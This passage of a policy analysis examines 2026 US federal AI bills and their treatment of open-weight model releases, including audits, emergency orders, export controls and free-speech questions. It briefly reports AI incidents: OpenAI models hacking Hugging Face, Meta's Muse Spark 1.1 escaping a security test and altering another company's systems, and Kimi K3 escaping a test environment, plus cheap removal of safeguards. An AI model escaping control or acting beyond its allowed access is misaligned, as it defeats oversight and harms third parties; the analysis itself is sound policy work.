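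DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft borrowed heavily from California and New York law and from the Illinois bill. The draft would also have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed auditor to assess whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as relief for open-source developers, because it would have replaced a California rule on disclosing training data that applies to developers of every size. That relief depended on a developer's size, though, not on whether it published its weights.

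The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and then turned the draft's Commerce Department provisions into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The act keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and divides developers into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
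| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

An open-weight developer can train a powerful model and stay in the lowest tier. The model from the SB 1047 examples cost $120 million in computing, far less than $1 billion.

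### Publication as a "substantial modification"

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying", so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model that is new or "includes a substantial modification".

The FRONTIER Act also closes the gap that the state laws leave for staged releases. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" and gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. If K3 is a frontier model, Moonshot would have had to publish one report by 16 July and another by 27 July, when it released the weights.

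Under the definition's final condition, a change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that releasing a model's weights was not a substantial modification because the model was too weak to need another assessment. That reading would leave the definition's examples with little meaning, so the bill is more naturally read as assuming that publishing weights does require an assessment. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set criteria, which could settle the question.

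Even then, a smaller frontier developer could apparently publish the weights with a report on the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but no risk assessment. The report must include any risk assessments that the developer conducted under its safety framework, but only large frontier developers must have a framework.

The bill does not specify what the new assessment should test for larger developers. A developer could repeat its tests of the hosted model, but if it presented the results as evidence that publication was safe, it would risk breaking a rule against misleading statements, as it would under SB 53. The Under Secretary could use the minimum standards for frameworks to require tests on tampered versions. The penalty for violating the reporting rules is up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer up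 to $30 million.

The bill gives the developer no reason to wait for anyone's approval. It can publish the report and the weights at the same moment.

### "Loss of control" and unauthorised changes

The FRONTIER Act requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. The bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as one such incident, without defining the phrase. Unlike the state laws, it counts loss of control even if no death or injury results.

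As in the state laws, the phrase more naturally describes a model escaping its user's control than a developer giving up control of the weights. The bill supports this reading, because it requires frameworks to cover security only for "nonpublic model weights", and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control of such developer or a user". But without a threshold for harm, a developer might have to report every time it learns that a downloaded copy ignored its user's instructions. The Kill Switch Act's definition has a similar weakness, because it covers any goal the developer or operator did not intend.

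Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights also counts as an incident, even if it causes no harm. This rarely applies under an open licence, which authorises modification. But if a more cautious developer publishes its model under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards, each tampered copy is arguably an unauthorised modification, and the developer would have 72 hours to report each one it learns about.

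The reports could be valuable because the government would learn about dangerous versions before anyone was hurt. But a developer could avoid the work by choosing a more permissive licence. It would be better to base the duty on whether a modification significantly increases catastrophic risk than on whether the licence allows it.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

A very large frontier developer must hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, to assess whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The precautions meet this standard if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

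An auditor can give a hosted model credit for refusals, monitoring and the ability to ban users, but most of that credit disappears once someone downloads the weights of an open-weight model. A competent auditor would have to estimate what well-funded people could do with a tampered copy, and allow for future improvements in fine-tuning. It would also have to count benefits that the developer cannot observe, such as research on downloaded copies and use by companies that want to keep their data on their own machines.

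A more basic difficulty is that the standard considers a model's total benefits and risks. Suppose an auditor somehow arrives at the following figures, which are invented for illustration.

| | Hosted only | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated benefits | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Benefits minus expected loss | $39 billion | $30 billion |

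The published model passes because its $50 billion in benefits exceeds its $20 billion in expected losses. Compared with hosting, however, publication adds only $10 billion in benefits and $19 billion in expected losses. An auditor who made that comparison would advise against releasing the weights, but the definition does not require it. The definition also does not specify how to weigh deaths against economic gains, or whether to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

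A developer might argue that its model adds no risk because another open-weight model already gives the same help. The bill is inconsistent on this. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available", which favours the developer. But its exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, which suggests that the other model's help does not excuse the developer.

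The auditor must report at least every six months and recommend corrective actions. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The procedure does not directly oblige the developer to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

These steps suit hosted models, which a developer can repair or withdraw. If an auditor discovers a year after publication that a new fine-tuning method makes the weights dangerous, the developer can fix its own service and ask download sites to remove the worst versions, but it cannot reduce the risk from copies already downloaded to an acceptable level. The auditor therefore needs to examine the decision to release the weights before they are published. The bill does not guarantee this, because a developer may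 publish between two reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but by then the weights are public.

The licensing rules give auditors a strong reason to be cautious. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable risk, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An auditor that approved an open-weight release in good faith could lose its licence years later because someone invented a better way to tamper with the model. It might therefore recommend against publishing any model near the frontier. But auditors also have a commercial reason to be lenient, since the developer chooses its auditor and can presumably hire a less strict one.

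### Emergency orders over published weights

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, the Secretary could arguably act as soon as that risk exists, without showing that a disaster is close. The Secretary does not have to weigh the model's benefits, so a model could satisfy its auditor and still be subject to an order.

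This power is better suited to open-weight models than Homeland Security's would be, because it does not depend on an earlier incident. An order can also apply to "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could forbid a developer to publish the weights while letting it keep hosting the model.

The order works best before publication, but the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing even a provisional order. A developer of a hosted model gains little from the delay, but one determined to publish could release the weights during the notice period. The Secretary can skip the notice if the risk is too imminent, and would probably need to whenever publication was close. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. If an order on unpublished weights lapsed even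 briefly, the developer could publish them, which could not be undone.

After publication, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. This would probably include a cloud partner that hosts the model under contract with the developer, and perhaps a download site that keeps offering the developer's files. It would not normally include a stranger who downloaded the model earlier and runs it independently.

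The bill extends each order to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned and merged ones, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading an order by retraining its model slightly and releasing it under another name. But if someone independent of the developer spends $600 to remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, the order covers the modified model without binding the person who made it. The Secretary could issue a separate order against that person only if they qualified as a frontier developer, which again depends on whose computing power the bill's cumulative compute clause counts.

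Emergency orders could therefore block a particular release, but they would not ban open-weight models generally. Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful. The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

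### State laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets of the bill's clause on state laws. The clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Unlike the June draft, the July bill sets no end date for this ban.

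For this clause, a developer is anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, including people who fine-tune open-weight models but not companies that only deploy one. A state therefore could not require someone who publishes a tampered frontier model to report a catastrophic incident involving it, even though the bill itself probably would not require a small modifier to report it.

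The clause may leave states free to go further in other ways. A state could argue that it may still ban the deployment of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York's abandoned provision would have done, because such a ban is not clearly a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. California's image-labelling rules would probably survive too, because they do not concern catastrophic risks. The June draft would have replaced part of those rules with voluntary standards.

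### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

Four groups that favour AI safety rules, including the AI Policy Network and ControlAI, support the Kill Switch Act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, compared shutdown systems to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Politico also noted growing unease abroad about Washington's power over American models. Foreign customers who had downloaded a model's weights would have some protection from an American shutdown order.

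Opinions of the FRONTIER Act improved after the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further changes. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after opposing the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

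The missing whistleblower protections matter for open-weight releases because an employee may be the only person able to warn the government before the weights are public. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill lets anyone report an incident to the Under Secretary, but that employees who do so could lose their jobs. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the lack of funding for the Under Secretary's office. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for an existing Commerce Department centre to do similar work. An office without technical staff would struggle to judge a release in the few days between a hosted launch and publication of the weights.

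Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. That text could change the July wording on substantial modifications, loss of control and emergency orders. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the form that Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

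## Proposals to approve or block open-weight releases, July to December 2026

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials act against individual dangerous models. In the same weeks of July 2026, the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models as a group, which set off a public argument among the large AI companies. By autumn, members of both houses of Congress were working on rules that could let the government stop a release.

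### Talk of banning Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 started the dispute by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Within days of its launch on 16 July, the administration had reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese models. Officials also considered sanctions on Chinese developers for distillation (training their models on the outputs of American ones), which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "theft".

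One accusation was that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Mike Masnick (2026), founder of the technology blog Techdirt, reported that several people he had spoken to did not see how this was possible, because Fable 5 had been available so briefly.

The administration was divided. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, publicly championed open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that he was also among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

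A ban on Chinese models would depend on who trained the model. SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the state laws apply to developers from any country, based on compute, money or risk. The ban would still let an American company publish an equally dangerous model.

### The open letter

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed within days. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces it.

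The signatories conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders being able to detect it, while many independent researchers can look for flaws in an open model. They wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

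The letter makes a good case against banning open-weight models as a category. It does not discuss blocking a particular model that has failed a test for dangerous abilities, and its argument is weaker there. If lawmakers wait for a demonstrated harm before acting, the weights will already be public. Some signatories also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run.

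### Anthropic's position and Masnick's charge

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement published by the company that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

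Amodei doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Masnick saw this as a repeat of an old dispute about open-source software, where publishing the code has led to faster repairs. But engineers can distribute a software patch in hours, and there is no equivalent for a new disease.

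Amodei proposed three measures: stricter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In Masnick's summary, Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He accepted that chip controls do not target open-weight publishing as a business model and that there are legitimate reasons for testing, though he feared that only the largest companies could afford to comply. He objected mainly to the crackdown on distillation, arguing that testing would catch dangerous abilities however a model had acquired them, so the crackdown would only hurt cheaper competitors.

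Masnick is right that cheap open-weight models would probably improve more slowly without distillation. But Amodei's main reason for the crackdown was to stop China's government from catching up with the United States in AI, and pre-release testing does nothing to prevent that. A distillation rule also does not amount to a ban on open-weight models, because developers could still publish models trained in other ways.

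Mandatory testing could come closer to an effective ban, depending on details that Amodei left open. He did not say what should happen to a model that fails, or whether testers should first try to remove its safeguards. If they did, and failure blocked release, a developer might be allowed to host a model but not to publish its weights. Amodei seemed to accept that possibility, writing that any extra risk from open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

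Thinking Machines, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposed a more gradual approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer would repeatedly choose "the most open option the evidence supports". According to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*, the stages begin with monitored access through the developer's own service and end with full publication of the weights. Between stages, the company would support defenders and work with safety researchers. It also wants to find out whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

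The monitored stage would show what customers try to do with a model and how well its safeguards hold up. It would show much less about what people could do with the weights, since customers of a hosted service cannot edit them. A developer would still need to test copies with altered weights before the final stage. The proposal is also voluntary, so a competitor that wanted to release sooner could ignore it.

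### The voluntary federal review

The federal government's review is also voluntary. Executive Order 14409 set up a framework under which companies may submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent draft details to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly proposed changes. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would carry out the reviews. At that point, SmarterX listed how open and closed models would be treated among the questions to watch.

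Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar, has argued for including open-weight models in the review. A strong reason to include them is that nobody can withdraw the weights if the NSA finds a serious weakness after publication.

Including them would not be enough. The testers would also have to examine tampered versions and look beyond cybersecurity, since some of the worst feared misuses of open weights are biological. They would need time as well. K3's weights were released only eleven days after its hosted launch, so a 30-day review would have had to begin well before the launch.

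A Chinese developer has little reason to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Once the weights are public, the NSA can download them and run any test without the developer's permission. The results could help hospitals and power companies prepare for new kinds of attack, but they would come too late to affect the release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for a stronger order because the country should not accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith". One option is to make the review compulsory. According to King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the government access to frontier models, but would not require government approval before release or oblige anyone to fix problems found in testing. Under the bill, the NSA's director would share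 guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions".

Under Warner's bill, an open-weight developer could learn from the NSA that its model was dangerous without safeguards and still publish the model the next day. The warning might influence the developer anyway. If someone later used the model in an attack, victims could try to strengthen a negligence claim by citing the warning as evidence that the developer had known of the danger.

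The bill also defines a frontier model by what it can do, without a fixed compute threshold. That definition could cover the distilled models that the state laws miss. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until after testing it.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill that went further than Warner's. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. The negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that, under one version of the duty, the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove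 that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

SB 1047 also relied on reasonable care, but gave a developer up to 30 days after release to send California its risk assessment. With a power to demand proof, the secretary could ask an open-weight developer for its test results before release, provided the secretary knew the release was coming.

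An open-weight developer could offer little evidence beyond its work before release, such as filtering the training data and testing tampered copies of the model. That should be enough if the tests found nothing alarming. But if they showed that the model could give substantial help with a weapon, probably no proof would satisfy the secretary, and the duty would in practice rule out publishing that model.

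Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). He has a bill with Warner and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey. His argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because a law passed after a disaster could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Masnick had made the opposite accusation in July, that the company wanted rules that would hold back open-weight competitors. Both writers suspected that Anthropic was putting its business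 interests first.

### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. A discussion draft followed. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

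Jacob Robinson, a critic of the bill, claims that it would require permission to publish a model and make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, considers the bill the minimum needed.

Whether a law requires permission depends on what happens if officials do nothing.

| Type of rule | Officials object | Officials do nothing |
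|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing only | Developer may publish | Developer may publish |
| Power to block a release | Developer may not publish | Developer may publish |
| Permission requirement | Developer may not publish | Developer may not publish |

The sponsors' announcement describes a power to block releases. Jacobs referred to "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. With only that power, a developer could release a model without prior approval unless officials blocked it.

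Maloy's description is more compatible with Robinson's reading. She wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use, and said the bill would have outside reviewers check their work. This would be a permission requirement if developers had to wait for the reviewers to approve a release, even if the reviewers worked for a private company, but not if the reviewers only reported their findings. The announcement doesn't make clear which the sponsors intend, so whether the claim is correct depends on how the bill words the reviewers' role.

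The announcement also does not mention fine-tuned versions. Jacobs promised civil penalties "for violations", which suggests that a developer would be penalised for breaking its own duties, and not automatically for everything a stranger did with its model. The same distinction mattered in the debate over SB 1047. Publishing a powerful model would be a gamble on what strangers do with it only if the developer were liable for every modified version, however carefully it had tested for tampering.

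Robinson and Bullock could both be right about permission, because requiring permission might be the minimum that would work for open weights. Officials would have to use an emergency power before the developer uploads the files, and they may not know that a release is planned. Lawmakers could require, say, 30 days' notice of any plan to publish a frontier model's weights, and let the developer go ahead if nobody objected. This would delay releases, but an understaffed agency could not block one by failing to answer.

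Unlike the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Stricter state rules would affect open-weight developers more than hosts, because a hosted service can turn away customers in one state, at least roughly, but a developer cannot keep published weights out of that state for long. A single state that banned risky releases, as New York nearly did, could therefore influence what developers published everywhere.

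Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders. They could answer most of Robinson's concerns by adding clauses that specify whether outside reviewers can hold up a release and limit liability to modifications the developer should have foreseen.

### How far a ban could reach

None of these proposals could remove a model that is already public, and the United States has no practical way to enforce its laws on most copies abroad. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective and would therefore need the Chinese government's cooperation. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

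In the United States, the government would have more control over hosts than over downloads. It could order companies to stop hosting K3, which would cut off most American users. Large businesses would probably also comply with a ban on using Chinese models, since their lawyers and customers would insist on it. But a criminal running a smaller open-weight model at home would be very hard to detect.

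K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, larger American hosts could not sign one. Smaller hosts, which need no agreement, might be able to continue, depending on how the sanctions treated software that people already had. It would be harder to restrict a model under the Apache licence this way, because nobody needs to deal with its developer to use it.

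The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky shows the difficulty. It prohibited Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States, but did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had. Antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, whereas downloaded weights keep working indefinitely.

A ban would also have to define "Chinese model". An American company might download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tune it on medical records and sell the result to hospitals. If that product still counts as Chinese, the ban would cover many American products, including some whose buyers don't know where the weights came from. But anyone could escape the ban with a few dollars of extra training if fine-tuning makes the model American. The one-third rule in the EU's guidelines could be the dividing line, but under it nearly every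 fine-tuned version of a Chinese model would still count as Chinese.

Masnick's warning about commercial effects is also plausible. He compared open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argued that if they were restricted, the wider open ecosystem would be built on foreign tools. This argument is stronger against restricting American open-weight models than Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models might create demand for American replacements, although companies would lose useful tools until those arrived.

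Export controls work in the opposite direction, limiting what leaves the country. They can restrict access to a hosted model, as the Commerce Department did in June with Anthropic's. They are of little use once weights are public, because American export rules generally do not apply to published software and technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but likewise exempted published weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Controls on chips slow the training of new models, whether or not their developers plan to publish them, but do nothing about existing ones.

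### Whether weights are protected speech

In the 1990s the US government treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export that needed a licence. Two court challenges to those rules are the nearest precedents for a ban on publishing weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although the full court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

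This reasoning fits weights less well than source code. The *Bernstein* panel relied on the fact that programmers can read source code and learn from it, and nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights in the same way. But researchers do study weights, and they share them to show what a training method achieves, which is at least partly communication.

Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but treated the order as targeting what the program did. A court that took this approach to weights would ask whether a restriction served an important purpose and avoided burdening much more speech than necessary. An order against one model that had given testers substantial help with a biological weapon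 would have a good chance of surviving, but a ban on every Chinese model, including harmless ones, would be harder to justify.

Supporters of a ban on Chinese models might cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *TikTok v. Garland*, which upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States. Masnick noticed that the arguments against Chinese AI were nearly identical to those against TikTok. But the court relied on the danger that China's government could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. That concern applies to Moonshot's hosted service, which receives its customers' questions, but hardly to a copy of K3 that an American company downloads and runs on its own servers, because the company need not send Moonshot anything.

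A permission requirement would face another obstacle because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get approval before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film. If weights have the same protection, a review with no deadline would be very vulnerable to a legal challenge, while a notice period that ended automatically would be easier to defend.

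Courts have occasionally stopped a publication in advance because of the danger it posed. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

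## How control tests change the incentive to publish weights

A safety law can change how many open-weight models developers release even if it blocks none of them, because developers consider the burdens it would impose when they decide whether to publish. Some people expect developers to stop publishing weights if the law makes them responsible for other people's copies. Others expect a control test to encourage publishing, because a developer that publishes its weights no longer has to monitor most of the model's users, report what they do or be able to shut the model down.

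### The fear of answering for other people's copies

Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised the first concern during the debate over SB 1047. He said open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". His remark appears on Chamber of Progress' opposition campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. "Indefinite" describes a real difference, because a developer that has published the weights cannot limit its future exposure by withdrawing the model, as a host can.

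Ball called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". He expected open-weight developers' yearly statements to the attorney general to amount to admissions that their models were less secure than closed ones, and he thought the state would use these statements against the developers.

Howard's version of the argument was that rules about releasing weights would hurt only the open competitors of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 2024, those three companies published the weights of few or no significant language models, so the rules would have affected them little.

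Li thought the bill would also discourage customers. In Kohler's summary of her argument, companies would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. The final control test removed this concern for downloaded copies. It may even have made downloadable models more attractive to customers, since those who fear a shutdown have a good reason to download a model instead of renting access to one.

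Mistaken beliefs about a law can also deter people from publishing weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open models, found that members thought regulation discouraged openness and cited SB 1047's "kill switch" as a requirement that open distribution could not meet. The final bill did not require a kill switch for downloaded copies.

Mowshowitz replied that SB 1047 would stop a release only if the developer could not publish the model with reasonable care. He argued that if this held back open models more than closed ones, it would be because open models were more dangerous. This is a good answer for a model that clearly gives substantial help with a weapon. It is less convincing for a model that is probably harmless but hard to test, because the developer bears all the legal risk of publishing and receives only part of the benefit.

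Tse and colleagues list four main benefits of open weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and the spread of power beyond a few companies and countries. Most of these benefits go to people other than the developer. For example, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried commercial services, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. A developer has little financial reason to consider such benefits when deciding whether to publish weights.

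### The reward for giving up control

Mowshowitz also made the opposite complaint about the same bill. He wrote that the control test gave open models a "special exemption" from an important safety requirement, and that this could be a serious problem if the world ever needed to shut one down.

A law that excuses a developer from duties once it has published a model's weights gives it a reason to publish them. Defenders of control tests usually argue that the tests excuse developers only from duties they cannot carry out. That is mostly true after publication, but the developer could have carried out those duties if it had chosen to keep hosting the model.

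MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to a larger exemption, the apparent omission of all open-weight models from the voluntary federal review of frontier models. Publishing the weights could therefore excuse a developer even from testing before release, which it is able to do. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thought it made no sense to test that version less rigorously.

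His example also shows that a model can be dangerous even if no one tampers with it. Muse Spark 1.1 misbehaved without anyone removing its safeguards, and MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment too, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Most people who download a model never try to make it more dangerous, and they benefit from its safeguards even if a criminal could remove them.

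Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers only hosted services, a gap he has acknowledged. He told CNBC that open-weight models were "a difficult problem" because the government can't work with a company to fix a model that other people have already downloaded and changed. He did not rule out including open-weight models in an alert system later, which would remove part of the incentive to publish weights.

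### A worked comparison

The size of the reward depends on how much the duties cost. Commey describes a laboratory's payoff from a release as its profit minus the share of the resulting harm it must pay for. Subtracting the cost of legal duties as well gives a simple way to compare publishing with hosting. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a company that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions expects to make $100 million from a model if it only hosts the model, and $95 million if it also publishes the weights, because other hosts would take some of its customers. Monitoring, incident reporting and a shutdown system would cost $12 million for its full set of users. After publication, many of those users would leave, and the same duties would cost $4 million for the rest.

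The model may be harmless or dangerous. For simplicity, the company's safeguards are assumed to work, so hosting causes no expected harm in either case. Publishing the dangerous model creates a 2% chance of a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $200 million. The company expects to pay only 1% of that, or $2 million, because victims may not be able to prove that it was careless, and the damage would far exceed its assets.

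Now consider three rules:

- **Duties for every copy.** The company pays the full $12 million whether or not it publishes. If it publishes, it also pays a $30 million fine, because it cannot shut down other people's copies.
- **Duties only for controlled copies.** The company pays $12 million if it hosts and $4 million if it publishes.
- **A control test with a strict assessment before release.** The company also spends $2 million on testing, including tests of tampered copies, and may not publish the dangerous model.

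| Rule | Hosting only | Publishing the harmless model | Publishing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety duties | $100 million | $95 million | $93 million |
| Duties for every copy | $88 million | $53 million | $51 million |
| Duties only for controlled copies | $88 million | $91 million | $89 million |
| Control test and assessment | $86 million | $89 million | Prohibited |

Without safety duties, the company hosts both models. Under the control test, it publishes both, because publishing saves the $8 million cost of the duties and loses only $5 million in business. Publishing the dangerous model gains the company $1 million and exposes everyone else to $200 million in expected harm. Adding the assessment stops that release but leaves the company free to publish the harmless model.

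Suppose instead that a company sells chips and makes $103 million by publishing a model, because people who run it buy the company's hardware, and $100 million by hosting it. With no safety duties, the company publishes both models. If duties apply to every copy, it would make $61 million by publishing the harmless model and $88 million by hosting it, so it then hosts that model. This is the deterrence that Askonas and Ball feared. Under a control test, the company publishes it again.

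Both concerns can therefore be right, about different companies. Duties for every copy can deter a company that wanted to publish, while a control test can lead one that slightly preferred hosting to publish instead. Neither rule has much effect on a company with a strong commercial preference. If publishing cost the subscription company $30 million in lost business, saving $8 million in duties would not persuade it to publish. The saving may also be smaller than $8 million, since many hosts would monitor their users anyway to catch fraud and copying by competitors.

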